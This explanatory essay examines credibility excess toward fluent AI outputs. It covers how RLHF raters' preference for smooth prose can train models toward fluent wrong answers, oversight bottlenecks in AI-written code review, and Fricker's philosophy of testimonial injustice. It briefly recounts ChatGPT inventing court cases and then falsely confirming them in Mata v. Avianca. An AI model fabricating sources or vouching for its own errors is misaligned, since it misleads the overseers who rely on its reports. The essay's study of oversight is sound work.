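# Credibility excess toward fluent AI systems in human oversight

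## How people oversee AI systems, and why belief comes into it

An *overseer* of an AI system is a person who must accept, reject or rate its output. Some overseers do this while a company is still training the system, and others do it afterwards, in hospitals, law offices and software teams. Both groups often face answers that they cannot check, or don't have time to check, and must then decide how far to believe the source. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *credibility excess* for giving a source more belief than the evidence about it supports. A system that writes well is an obvious candidate for such excess.

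Most of the systems in question are *large language models*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Given some text, such a model computes how likely each possible word or piece of a word is to come next. To produce a sentence or a page, the program repeatedly picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that the parameters also come to hold a great deal of information about the world. Users can retrieve this information by asking questions.

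This first stage, though, trains a model to produce the kind of text people write. The most likely continuation is often a true statement, but not always. The grammar and tone are much the same either way, so a model's false answers tend to read like its true ones.

### Rating answers during training

A model fresh from the first stage continues text, which is less useful than it sounds: given a question, it may well produce five more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, usually on example conversations first and then by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In its standard form, the model produces two answers to the same request, and an overseer, often a paid rater, reads both and picks the better one. The developers collect many thousands of such choices and use them to fit a second program, the *reward model*, which assigns a single number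 r to any answer. They choose the numbers so that, as nearly as possible,

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores split the raters evenly. A lead of one point means that raters pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. (Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model that chases the score without limit finds strange text that scores well and helps nobody.)

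That formula has no term for truth, and the reward model learns which answers raters pick, so it tracks accuracy only as far as the raters do. Suppose raters compare two equally accurate answers to a medical question they know little about, and choose the smoother one 73% of the time. The fitted reward model will then score the smoother answer one point higher. If the raters' medical knowledge makes a correct answer worth only half a point more than an incorrect one, a smooth wrong answer will outscore a clumsy right one, and training will push the language model towards the smooth wrong answer. Raters' individual careless mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias they share does not, and collecting more data from the same raters only makes the estimate of that bias more precise.

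Human raters are no longer the only source of such scores. Developers can score answers automatically when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program must pass a set of tests. Where no such check exists, they can have another language model judge answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Marchal and colleagues credit this method with extending reward learning to subjects without automatic checks. People still have to decide what goes into the rubric and whether to believe the judging model's scores.

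### Checking answers in use

After release, the overseer is whoever receives the output and is responsible for what happens next. A doctor reads a suggested diagnosis and decides whether to treat the patient for it. An engineer reviews a *pull request*, a bundle of proposed changes to a program, and approves it or sends it back. Professionals now also use these systems to form beliefs and make decisions in legal guidance, hiring and policy advice, according to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026).

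A rater usually compares two answers, and the contrast can expose an error in one of them, while a doctor usually sees only one answer. A rater's mistake can also affect everyone who uses the model, because the model is trained on it. A doctor's mistake affects one patient, but nobody averages it with other people's judgments before it takes effect.

*Reliance* means acting on a system's output. Overseers overrely when they accept a wrong output and underrely when they reject a right one. Researchers commonly call reliance appropriate when users accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Karnatak and colleagues object that this standard covers only what the user did. If one engineer approves a sound change after reading it closely, and another approves it because the description looked professional, both meet the standard. But the second engineer is presumably more likely to approve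 an unsound change that looks professional.

People's reliance on a claim can also differ from their belief in it. A doctor who seriously doubts a diagnosis may still start treatment because waiting would be worse. She may also be quite sure of a diagnosis but order another test because hospital rules require one. People's actions are only weak evidence of what they believed when time pressure, rules or the consequences of a mistake also influenced the choice.

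### Why overseers often cannot check

Belief matters in oversight because an overseer often can't simply check whether an AI system is right. It may take days of treatment to learn whether a diagnosis is correct. A program can pass every test and still fail in a situation that nobody thought to test. An overseer may also lack the expertise to see an error even with unlimited time, which is frequently why she wanted the system's help.

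More often, checking is possible but difficult. Karnatak and colleagues discuss legal research tools that attach real court cases to their answers. A lawyer can detect an invented case by searching for it. Detecting that a real case doesn't support the claim takes much more work, because the lawyer must read the case, find the relevant passage, work out whether it is part of the court's ruling or a non-binding remark, and make sure that the law hasn't changed since. The citation makes the answer look well supported before anyone has checked it.

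People sometimes skip even an easy check. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, which Karnatak and colleagues also describe, two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, with plausible names and quotations. After others questioned whether the decisions existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which produced a confirmation. The lawyer could have settled the matter by searching a legal database. The court sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

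How much an overseer checks an AI system's work depends on how much she already believes the system. Suppose a check takes c minutes and always finds the error if there is one, and an undetected error takes L minutes to repair. Then checking saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is greater than c/L. For an engineer who needs five minutes to check a change that could take ten hours to repair, the threshold is 5/600, a little under 1%. If she puts the chance of an error at 1 in 200, she will approve the change without checking it. If the true chance is 1 in 20, she saves five minutes each time she skips the check but loses thirty on average. Even a careful engineer can make this mistake, by applying a reasonable rule to a wrong belief about the system. The mistake tends to persist because she does not look for the errors that would correct her belief.

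The volume of work makes this most visible in software. Citing the share prospectus of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times that of 2024, and engineers increasingly "direct and review" instead of writing line by line. Montoro notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code goes into use without human changes, a figure that would be more interesting for oversight. According to The Decoder, Claude's share of the code going into Anthropic's products was in the low single digits before February 2025.

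Nobody reads 45 times as much code with the same care. Anthropic had acknowledged the problem when output per engineer had only tripled in a year. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced a tool that sends a team of AI agents to look for bugs in each pull request, called review a bottleneck and said that many pull requests were skimmed instead of read closely. Before Anthropic adopted the tool, 16% of its own pull requests received substantive review comments; afterwards 54% did. If the comments are good, that is a large increase in the errors and doubts raised. Clinton, writing from inside the company's security team in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, describes the resulting division of labour: Claude has become the main creator and reviewer of code, while human engineers set the intent and keep the final approval.

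The engineer who gives that approval may now have both a change written by an AI system and an AI system's report on the change. The report can be very useful, but she must decide how far to believe it, and an error that both systems are prone to will get past both. She also can't always rely on knowing the program well. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) covers Anthropic's account of how it reviews the code of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 90% of which Claude writes. By that account, nobody has a complete mental picture of the program, and one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

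The work that people oversee extends beyond code. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But the company does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive generations of leading models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

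### Judging the source

Marchal and colleagues, following the philosopher John Hardwig, observe that no one has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone depends on what scientists, journalists and other experts tell them. When a person believes something because somebody said it, philosophers call that kind of evidence *testimony*. Whether a language model can testify in the full sense is disputed, since it may have no beliefs and no intention to inform anybody. The overseer's practical problem looks much the same in either case, because she must still decide how much weight to give a statement she can't easily check.

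An overseer needs some sign of whether a source is right. Karnatak and colleagues take up the philosopher Edward Craig's idea of the *good informant*, who is competent and shows it in a way the inquirer can detect. A source can be right nearly every time and still be of little use to an overseer who can't tell which statements to doubt. In people, the signs might include training, a record of past answers, a stake in the outcome, or having witnessed the event. A language model's good record on one kind of task may be weak evidence about another, because its performance can drop sharply even between tasks that look alike to the user.

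The overseer always has the text itself to judge by. *Fluency* is how easily a text reads, and here it includes grammar, order, detail and a confident tone. Fluency is some evidence that a person's writing is correct, since people who understand a subject can often explain it clearly. It is much weaker evidence that a language model's answer is correct, because training leads the model to write good prose whether the answer is right or wrong.

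An invented case compares the two kinds of source. On a surgical ward at night, a patient who had a hip operation two days ago becomes short of breath. The ward doctor opens the hospital's AI system and reads a paragraph diagnosing pneumonia. The paragraph is well written. It presents the fever, raised white-cell count and shadow on the chest X-ray in a sensible order, gives a sentence to each of two other possibilities, and ends with an antibiotic and a dose. While she is reading, a nurse hesitantly tells her that he thinks the patient's left calf is bigger than the right. He says he isn't sure it was like that this morning and that he may be wrong.

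This patient has a blood clot in the leg, and a piece of it has broken off and lodged in the lung. This causes breathlessness, sometimes with a fever and a shadow on the X-ray. The clot also explains why one calf is swollen, which pneumonia does not. Antibiotics won't treat the clot, and it can kill. Nobody had entered the swollen calf in the patient's record, so the system diagnosed pneumonia without that information, and nothing in its text shows that the information was missing.

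The doctor could learn a good deal by walking to the bed and looking at both legs, and then order a scan. But she has other patients waiting, and whether she goes now, in an hour or not at all depends on what she makes of the paragraph and the nurse before she has looked. The relevant evidence about the system is how often its diagnoses have turned out right in patients like this one, and whether it had the facts it needed. The relevant evidence about the nurse is that he has just seen the leg, and how his past reports have held up. Polish and hesitation reveal very little of this. (His "may be wrong" might even count in his favour, if he is someone who says so only when he has real doubts and reports the swelling anyway.)

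In another case, the swollen calf could be an old injury and the system's paragraph correct, so the story doesn't support a general rule of believing hesitant people over polished machines. If the system has a strong record, the doctor has good reason to favour pneumonia at first, and the nurse's report should then make her less confident in it. She can go wrong by being too confident at the start or by adjusting too little, and the errors compound, because the swelling counts against the diagnosis only to the extent that she believes the nurse. The system's prose may sway her, as may the nurse's manner or a habit of following the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. How much should the doctor believe the system and the nurse, and what makes her misjudge this?

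## Fricker's account of credibility deficit and excess

Hearers should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, the first chapter of her book *Epistemic Injustice*, calls this duty obvious, "epistemological nuance aside". Philosophers have since debated that nuance, and have debated even more her claim that giving a speaker too little credibility can wrong him, while giving him too much generally does not.

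Credibility, in this sense, is the hearer's judgment of how trustworthy a speaker is on the matter. Fricker takes trustworthiness to consist of competence and sincerity, as Luzzi notes in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)*. The nurse on the surgical ward is competent about the swollen calf if he got a proper look at it and can recognise swelling. He is sincere if he is reporting what he thinks he saw. The doctor could misjudge either, and she probably doesn't judge them separately. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker views credibility judgments as a kind of perception, so a speaker simply strikes the hearer as believable or doubtful.

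People often know little about the person talking to them, so they rely on stereotypes, meaning shared assumptions about what people of a certain kind are like. This can be reasonable, as when a customer believes a pharmacist about a dose, but it goes wrong when the stereotype embodies a prejudice.

### How prejudice moves a credibility judgment

Fricker defines a *credibility excess* as more credibility than the speaker would have had without the prejudice, and a *credibility deficit* as less. This definition compares a prejudiced judgment with an unprejudiced one, but the hearer's duty is to judge credibility by the evidence. The two standards can give different answers because an unprejudiced hearer can also be wrong. The evidence seems the better standard, since Fricker also discusses deficits not caused by prejudice.

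Fricker's first example is accent. An accent suggests where a speaker grew up and what schooling he had, and it often affects how far people believe him, especially if they meet only once. Fricker thinks the effect is usually small and hard to notice, and that even a very prejudiced hearer usually won't believe an incredible story because of the speaker's accent. But a small effect can still matter. Suppose a hearer accepts a claim once she thinks it at least 80% likely. An accent that raises her estimate from 30% to 34% makes little difference, but one that raises it from 78% to 82% leads her to accept the claim, even though only evidence should do that.

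A deficit can also come from an honest mistake. In one of Fricker's examples, a philosopher searches the web for an academic she has met, finds him listed under medical sciences and takes him for a medic. When he criticises a theory in her own field, ethics, she gives his opinion less weight than she would give a fellow ethicist's. He is in fact an ethicist who works in a medical department. The philosopher has underrated him, but Fricker thinks she has done him no real injustice, and would think so even if the search had been hopelessly careless. On Fricker's view, a misjudgment wrongs the speaker only if it involves something ethically bad, by which she means prejudice.

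Fricker's main example of a credibility deficit comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, an all-white jury tries Tom Robinson, a young black man, on a charge of raping a white girl. His lawyer proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been disabled since a boyhood accident. When Robinson explains that he used to help the girl with chores because he felt sorry for her, the answer counts against him, since the white people in the courtroom consider it presumptuous for a black man to pity a white person. The jury convicts him. On Fricker's reading, the jurors really don't believe Robinson, rather than privately thinking him innocent, because prejudice has shaped how they perceive him as a witness.

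Fricker defines the central case of *testimonial injustice*, which Robinson suffers, as a credibility deficit owing to identity prejudice in the hearer. *Identity prejudice* is prejudice for or against people because of their social identity, such as race, gender or class. The negative kind rests on a widespread, disparaging association that resists counter-evidence because the people who hold it have some ethically bad emotional investment in it. Such prejudice tends to affect its targets at work, at school, in politics and in the courts, and Fricker calls the resulting injustice systematic. She contrasts it with the case of scientists whose papers go to referees with a dogmatic dislike of their research method. These scientists also suffer a testimonial injustice, which may seriously harm their careers, but they don't face it in the rest of their lives.

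### The argument that excess is no injustice

In a 1998 paper, Fricker wrote as if credibility excess and deficit were both injustices, but she says in a footnote to the 2007 chapter that she has changed her mind. She grants that people might naturally call it unjust when someone gets unduly high credibility just for speaking with a certain accent, but argues that this is still not testimonial injustice.

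1. Questions about fair shares arise for goods such as wealth and health care, which are finite and may run short, so that people compete for them.
2. Credibility is not generally finite in that way.
3. There is also no puzzle about how much credibility each speaker should get, because the evidence settles it.
4. So a speaker with too much credibility has not taken an unfair share of anything, and the wrong in testimonial injustice must lie elsewhere.
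5. It lies in undermining or insulting someone as a *knower*, a person who can have knowledge and pass it on.
6. A hearer who gives a speaker too much credibility esteems her too highly as a knower, which is hardly an insult.
7. So credibility excess is not in itself a testimonial injustice.

Fricker tests the conclusion on two hard cases. One is an overburdened general practitioner whose patients ask him questions that call for a specialist. They have nobody else to ask, and they assume he knows. Admitting how little he knows would damage the confidence they need to have in him, so he does his best, aware that his advice could mislead them about something important. Their excessive belief in him places an ethical burden on him, but they have not slighted him as a knower.

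Fricker finds the other case harder. A man grows up in a ruling elite, and everyone around him defers to him. His school leaves him with a distinctive accent and a confident air that people take as signs of authority. All this helps his career, but it may also make him so arrogant that he can no longer take criticism or notice that he is wrong. If so, the people who kept believing him have, fairly literally, made a fool of him. Asked whether they have also wronged him as a knower, Fricker answers "probably Yes". She adds that the wrong is cumulative, since no single moment of deference harms him enough to count, whereas one disbelieving jury is enough to wrong Tom Robinson.

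Fricker's distinction seems fair, since a single flattering remark is unlikely to do someone serious intellectual harm. But it leaves her with a narrower claim than she seemed to be making. She accepts that credibility excess can damage someone as a knower, and now denies only that it can do so in a single exchange.

### When the compliment is an insult

Fricker's examples of people with too much credibility are a doctor, a professor and a member of the elite. Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, looks at people with much less social power. In one case, a man in a shop asks another customer where to find dryer sheets. When she says she doesn't work there, he replies that he knows that, "but you're a woman!" In another, American high-school students get stuck on an algebra problem and ask an Asian-American student nearby, because they have heard that Asian-Americans are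 good at maths.

Both hearers have credited a stranger with knowledge because of a stereotype. Davis argues that they also treat the stranger as interchangeable with anyone else in the same group. She quotes Uma Narayan, an Indian philosopher working in the West, whom people have consulted about Hindi films, goddess worship in South India and Tibetan Buddhism, none of which is her subject. Narayan usually replies to the Buddhism question that she knows about as much about it as her questioners probably know about Mexican Catholicism. A black undergraduate told Davis that during a seminar on an article about black men, the professor asked her, the only person of colour in the room, what her experience of this would be.

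Davis calls the harm *compulsory representation*. The others include the student in the conversation as a spokesperson for a group, a role that anyone who looked like her could have filled. The same person can face a credibility deficit on every other topic. One Latina professor reported that colleagues always singled her out to speak about the Latino population and otherwise ignored her research. Speaking for a group also takes time, and people in junior posts can find it hard to refuse.

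Credibility excess can insult a speaker as a knower through a single question in a seminar, even if the speaker hasn't faced a lifetime of such questions. Lackey makes the same point in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* about a black man whom others treat as an authority on drugs because he is black. He has good reason to take offence, whatever happens afterwards.

Fricker's best reply is probably that the stereotype insults the Asian-American student regardless of how much credibility he is given. If he happens to be the best mathematician in the school, the others may be right to expect a correct answer from him, and he can still resent their reason for expecting it. A case from Luzzi supports this reply. Some men accept what a woman tells them and then explain to her why it is true, apparently assuming that she can't have had good reasons of her own. Such a man may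 believe her statement exactly as much as he should while still slighting her as a knower.

But this reply would apply equally to credibility deficit. On Fricker's own account, a deficit that comes from an innocent error wrongs nobody, so prejudice is what makes a deficit wrong, too. If prejudice together with a deficit makes an injustice, it is hard to see why prejudice together with an excess never could. Fricker can still hold that deficit is the more serious form. Davis herself accepts that the harms of deficit are probably worse, all things considered, and warns against correcting for typecasting by believing marginalised speakers less.

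### Whether credibility can run short

Other critics consider how credibility excess affects people other than the speaker who receives it. Medina (2011), in *The relevance of credibility excess in a proportional view of epistemic injustice*, describes excess as an undeserved privilege and argues that one has to examine it over time and across patterns of social relations. He agrees with Fricker that credibility is not a scarce good like food or water, but he thinks judgments of credibility are always comparative, so that treating some people's word as specially authoritative implicitly treats other people's as worth less. Medina develops this view through his own reading of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The novel suits his argument because Fricker herself describes its trial as a "zero-sum contest" between the word of a black man and that of a white girl.

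Coady (2017), in *Epistemic injustice as distributive injustice*, rejects the premise that credibility isn't finite. Dyck (2025), in *Credibility excess as an epistemic injustice*, reports Coady's argument that giving everybody maximal credibility on every occasion would be irrational and psychologically impossible. That is true but doesn't quite answer Fricker's point, because a good can have an upper limit without one person's share reducing another's, just as every student in a class can in principle get full marks. Coady's further claim that people often do compete for credibility addresses her point more directly.

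Lackey explains when believing one person lowers another's credibility. If two people disagree about whether a restaurant is open, a hearer can still think both are generally trustworthy, since one has presumably made an innocent mistake. But if a woman reports that an acquaintance raped her during their only sexual encounter, and he says they had consensual sex several times, hardly anyone could be honestly mistaken about that, so believing him means concluding that she is lying. Lackey describes a real case in which police arrested a woman for making a false report after she accused her sister's fiancé of rape. The sister was charged with obstructing justice. The authorities later dropped the charges, and the police admitted mistakes. Lackey argues that they could have charged the sisters only by accepting the man's version.

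Giving one speaker too much credibility can hurt another. If two witnesses contradict each other on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If each is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and there is no other evidence, a hearer who rates both correctly should give each a 50% chance of being right. If she instead rates the first witness at 99% and the second still at 90%, the odds in favor of the first are 0.99 × 0.10 to 0.01 × 0.90, or 11 to 1. She now gives the second witness's statement about an 8% chance of being true, although her opinion of that witness's general reliability hasn't changed.

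Whether credibility is scarce depends on what "credibility" means. A hearer could rate everyone in a room as 90% reliable, so credibility isn't scarce if it means an estimate of how reliable a person is. It is scarce if it means belief in one of two contradictory statements, because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than one. *Scarcity in the Credibility Economy* (2025), a Bayesian analysis of the dispute, likewise concludes that the answer depends on which of two notions of credibility the disputants accept, and that distributive justice does apply to credibility, with some qualifications.

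Whittaker (2018) warns in *Adjust Both* that raising an unfairly low estimate may not be enough, and the same arithmetic supports this. If the hearer had started with a prejudice against the second witness and conscientiously corrected it, she would have reached 90% and still favoured the first witness for no good reason.

### Overrating oneself, one's colleagues and experts

Lackey sorts the excesses that hurt other people by who receives them. Male scientists might judge their female colleagues to be as reliable as the evidence suggests, but always think themselves more reliable and so not accept what the women report. Lackey calls this *hearer-excess*. If the men overrate each other, it is *peer-excess*. In both cases, the men give each woman the rating she deserves but still don't believe her.

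Lackey argues that the men have satisfied Fricker's norm but still wronged the women. This does not seem to hold for peer-excess, because the norm covers every speaker the hearer judges, and the men break it when they overrate one another. Hearer-excess is the better counterexample, since a norm about speakers does not cover how the hearer judges himself. Both cases do work as objections to Fricker's *definition* of testimonial injustice. The men have not underrated the women's reliability, yet it would be strange to conclude that they have not wronged the women as knowers.

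Lackey also denies that unfairness requires scarcity. Suppose the state owes every citizen a $10,000 tax break, and gives black citizens $10,000 and white citizens $20,000. The black citizens have a complaint even though they received all they were owed. There is some evidence that prejudice often takes this form. Lackey cites the psychologists Anthony Greenwald and Thomas Pettigrew, who found that discrimination in the United States comes more from favouring one's own group than from hostility to others. In one experiment they discuss, white subjects compared a black and a white college applicant, one with better school grades and the other with a better test score. The more prejudiced subjects put more weight on whichever measure favoured the white applicant.

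*Expert-excess* is believing someone more than the evidence supports because they count as an expert. Lackey's example, taken from a book by the legal scholar Deborah Tuerkheimer, is the prosecution of *Shaken Baby Syndrome* cases in American courts. Doctors testified that three symptoms together (bleeding beneath the outer membranes around the brain, bleeding in the retina, and brain swelling) could only come from violent shaking. They also testified that the baby would have lost consciousness at once, so the last person with the baby while it was alert must have shaken it. In 1996 a jury convicted Audrey Edmunds of reckless homicide on this testimony alone. She maintained her innocence throughout and received an eighteen-year sentence. From 2001 onwards, research showed that infections and illnesses such as sickle-cell anaemia could produce the same symptoms, and doctors learned that a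 baby might stay conscious for hours or days after an injury.

Lackey argues that in such trials no amount of ordinary evidence for the defence could have outweighed a single expert's testimony. That alone doesn't show a credibility excess. Suppose the rest of the evidence makes innocence a hundred times more likely than guilt. If the three symptoms really were ten thousand times more likely with shaking than without it, the odds would become a hundred to one for guilt, and the medical evidence *should* outweigh the rest. If they were only ten times more likely, the odds would still be ten to one for innocence. The doctors in effect gave jurors a figure like ten thousand, and most jurors in 1996 had no way to tell that the science didn't justify such confidence. Lackey replies that an equally reliable non-expert giving the same testimony would almost certainly not have secured these verdicts.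 That may be true, but a juror has reason to think an expert more reliable until she learns otherwise. The later prosecutions are a clearer case of excess, because prosecutors kept using the discredited science after the research had appeared, and courts left old convictions standing.

By then, anyone who looked could have found the evidence against the doctors' claims, and Lackey's other objection to Fricker concerns evidence of that kind. A hearer is responsible for the evidence she should have had as well as the evidence she has. Lackey gives the example of a daughter whose job is to make sure the cat is indoors on winter nights. She is busy texting, forgets to check, and believes he is inside. She has no evidence against this belief, but she isn't entitled to it, and her ignorance doesn't excuse the cat's frostbite. Similarly, a man who refuses to read his female colleagues' work may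 have no evidence that they are any good, and his low opinion of them may fully fit the evidence he has.

Lackey therefore proposes a *Wide Norm*, under which a hearer should match her credibility judgments of all the relevant people, including herself, to the evidence she has and should have, and then believe or doubt them accordingly. The objection about missing evidence succeeds against any reading of Fricker's norm that counts only the evidence the hearer happens to have. It preserves the requirement to match credibility to evidence but makes that requirement more demanding.

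### A simulation of a group that overrates itself

Dyck grants that credibility may never be scarce and looks instead for the unfairness in who becomes confident of the truth and how soon. He adapts a computer model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which doctors choose between an old treatment, known to work half the time, and a new one that is in fact better. The doctors know only that the new treatment is better or worse by some fixed margin, and each starts with a random degree of confidence that it is better. In every round, each doctor uses the treatment she currently favours and reports the results to all the others, and they update their confidence by Bayes' rule. They learn only from reports on the new treatment, so if at some point every doctor favours the old one, the learning stops and the community stays wrong permanently.

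Dyck's version adds errors by having every doctor report results correctly only 85% of the time. In the baseline runs, all doctors assume the correct figure for everyone. In the other runs, members of a dominant group assume 90%, 95% or 100% for themselves and one another, and the correct 85% for a marginalised group. The marginalised doctors assume the correct figure for everyone, so nobody in the model underrates anybody. Dyck ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with 12, 24 or 48 doctors, a marginalised group making up between a twelfth and half of the doctors, success rates for the new treatment from 51% to 70%, and between one and twenty trials per doctor in each round.

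A doctor who overrates a colleague reacts too strongly to her reports. For example, a new treatment might work either 60% or 40% of the time, and the colleague might report seven successes in ten. A doctor who began undecided and correctly allows for errors should become about 76% confident that the treatment works 60% of the time, while one who began undecided but thinks the colleague never errs would become about 84% confident. If she had reported three successes in ten, their confidence would drop to about 24% and 16%, respectively.

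Dyck counts the community as having reached the truth when every doctor is more than 99% confident in the new treatment. The more the dominant group overrated itself, the less often this happened, but when it did, it took fewer rounds on average. Lucky early results convinced the dominant doctors faster, while unlucky ones sent them back to the old treatment too soon. Both effects grew with the size of the dominant group. In successful runs, its members also passed 99% confidence before the marginalised doctors did, although everyone had seen the same reports.

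Dyck concludes that the excess is an epistemic injustice, because it makes everyone less accurate while the dominant group gets most of the benefit in speed. The loss of accuracy is the more telling result. The dominant doctors' head start appears only in runs that end well, and in the others the same habit makes them quicker to give up the better treatment. The marginalised doctors' speed showed no clear trend across the settings. A simulation can't settle whether it is unfair to them that others reach the better treatment first, because that is a moral question. Dyck presents the model as an account of how excess *could* produce an injustice, and notes that he tested only one level of reliability and no community with a marginalised majority.

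### What the deficit account can keep

Fricker could accept much of this. Dyck notes that Fricker has since become more open to the idea that a society can distribute education, information or expert advice unjustly. She could classify the marginalised doctors' complaint as that kind of injustice and reserve the term "testimonial injustice" for something that a hearer does to a speaker. She could also argue that the second of the two contradictory witnesses does suffer a deficit in how far the hearer believes her statement, and that this deficit is still what wrongs her, even though the first witness's excess caused it.

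This would require Fricker to drop her claim that credibility isn't finite, at least where people contradict each other, as they do in most trials. She would also have to ask what a hearer thought of the other speakers and of himself before she could tell whether he had treated one speaker justly. And it doesn't help with the student in the seminar, who has no rival witness and whom the professor insults by expecting too much.

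Nearly all of the dispute is about wrongs to speakers, or to people who compete with them to be believed. Credibility excess also harms hearers. Fricker says little about this harm because she is looking for a kind of injustice, and a mistaken hearer may have only herself to blame. Her overburdened doctor has an uneasy conscience, but his patients may get the wrong treatment.

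## Whether an AI can be given too much credibility, and who is wronged

Miranda Fricker's account concerns people judging other people. Applying it to a doctor who reads an AI system's diagnosis takes an argument like this one:

1. Overseers take an AI system's outputs as testimony, or as something close to it.
2. They judge the system partly by cues that they use for judging people.
3. One of those cues, fluency, works like a favourable stereotype, because it leads overseers to assume competence.
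4. The assumption resists counter-evidence, as prejudice does in Fricker's sense.
5. So overseers can give an AI system the kind of credibility excess that prejudice produces.

A person can believe a machine too much even if none of this is true, for instance by trusting a thermometer that has given absurd readings all week. The argument matters for the narrower question of whether overseers misjudge an AI system for the same reasons they misjudge a man with an upper-class accent.

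### Testimony or instrument

Bell notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) that most definitions of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and that current AI systems probably have no intentions. In *Real and Fake Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker (2023), not to be confused with Miranda Fricker, calls ChatGPT's output and a phone's spoken directions "fake testimony". Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting something is an action for which the speaker must answer. Because nobody can hold a machine to account for its claims, they argue, its outputs can't serve as reasons for belief in the way that a person's assertions do. On views like these, a language model is an instrument, so the doctor should ask whether it is accurate rather than whether it is honest.

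But the premise is about what overseers do, and people can treat something as testimony when it isn't. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) uses a distinction that Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig, between an informant, who tells people things, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. People argue with chatbots as they never would with a thermometer, accept "You're right, I was mistaken" as a correction, and get annoyed when the answers are evasive. Petruzella claims this only for ordinary conversational use, and grants that his evidence, which is partly introspective, falls short of social science. The lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* who asked ChatGPT whether its invented cases were real is still a good example, since the question makes sense only if one thinks ChatGPT might admit they weren't. A radiologist who reads a risk score off a screen may not be treating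 the system as an informant at all.

Bell proposes that philosophers *model* AI systems as testifiers, without claiming that they are testifiers. A conclusion about human speakers then carries over to AI systems only if it depends on features the two share. One difference is accountability. A nurse who falsely reported a swollen calf could lose his job, which gives the doctor some reason to believe him, whereas an AI system has no job to lose. This lack of accountability is the best reason for denying that AI outputs are testimony. It is also a reason to expect overseers to believe those outputs too much, since overseers who listen to the system as they would to an accountable speaker are crediting it with a safeguard that doesn't exist.

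### Cues for judging people

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe how a chatbot can feel like what the philosopher Don Ihde called a "quasi-other", more than an object but less than an animal or a person. ChatGPT's answers appear word by word, as though somebody were typing them, and use the pronoun "I". A pause before the answer can look like thought. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had worked on the company's LaMDA model, became convinced that it was conscious. Heersmink and colleagues expect people to trust a chatbot more the more human it seems to them, but stress that users vary a great deal and that some may not see it as human at all.

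Overseers might instead believe an AI system because it seems *unlike* a person. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, mention the perceived objectivity of AI-generated content, and Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that some systems don't get tired and have no career to protect. A doctor who believes the paragraph about pneumonia for these reasons is relying on a stereotype of machines. The doctor could still be giving the system too much credibility, but rougher prose would do little to correct that. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by labelling the same text as a person's or a machine's, and by showing the same machine's answers in polished and clumsy versions. The premise is only that overseers judge *partly* by human cues, so it would still hold if both explanations were true.

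### Fluency as a stereotype

Fluency can make a text more credible through a stereotype, even though it doesn't suggest a social group as a speaker's accent does. The stereotype is that people who write fluently usually know their subject. This generalisation about a kind of person is often fair, but it becomes a problem when a reader applies it to an AI system, which isn't a person.

Suppose that, in junior doctors' notes, polished prose is three times as common with correct diagnoses as with incorrect ones. A reader who starts out 50% confident that a diagnosis is correct should become 75% confident when she sees that the prose is polished. If a language model's prose is equally polished whether its diagnosis is correct or incorrect, the polish should leave her at 50%. She will still reach 75% if she reads the model's prose the way she reads the junior doctors' notes.

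The generalisation holds across models, since newer ones both write better and make fewer mistakes than those of a few years ago. Fluency is therefore some evidence about which *model* to use, but it doesn't help an overseer decide which answers from one model to doubt. When Heersmink asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when the *Mona Lisa* was painted, it answered 1802, nearly three centuries after Leonardo's death, and that answer reads as easily as it would with the right date.

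Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs, such as hesitation and self-doubt, that help people notice when a human expert is failing. That claim is too strong for current chatbots, which often give hedged answers. But hedges help an overseer only if they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and the overseer can't tell from the wording whether they do.

### Whether the assumption resists evidence

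The comparison with prejudice is weakest on motive. Miranda Fricker holds that prejudiced people ignore counter-evidence because of an ethically bad emotional investment, and a doctor who trusts an AI's well-written paragraph usually has no such investment. The doctor is more like the philosopher in Fricker's example who mistakes an ethicist for a medic, and Fricker does not blame that philosopher. If two or three bad diagnoses would change the doctor's mind, the doctor has made an ordinary mistake about a new kind of source.

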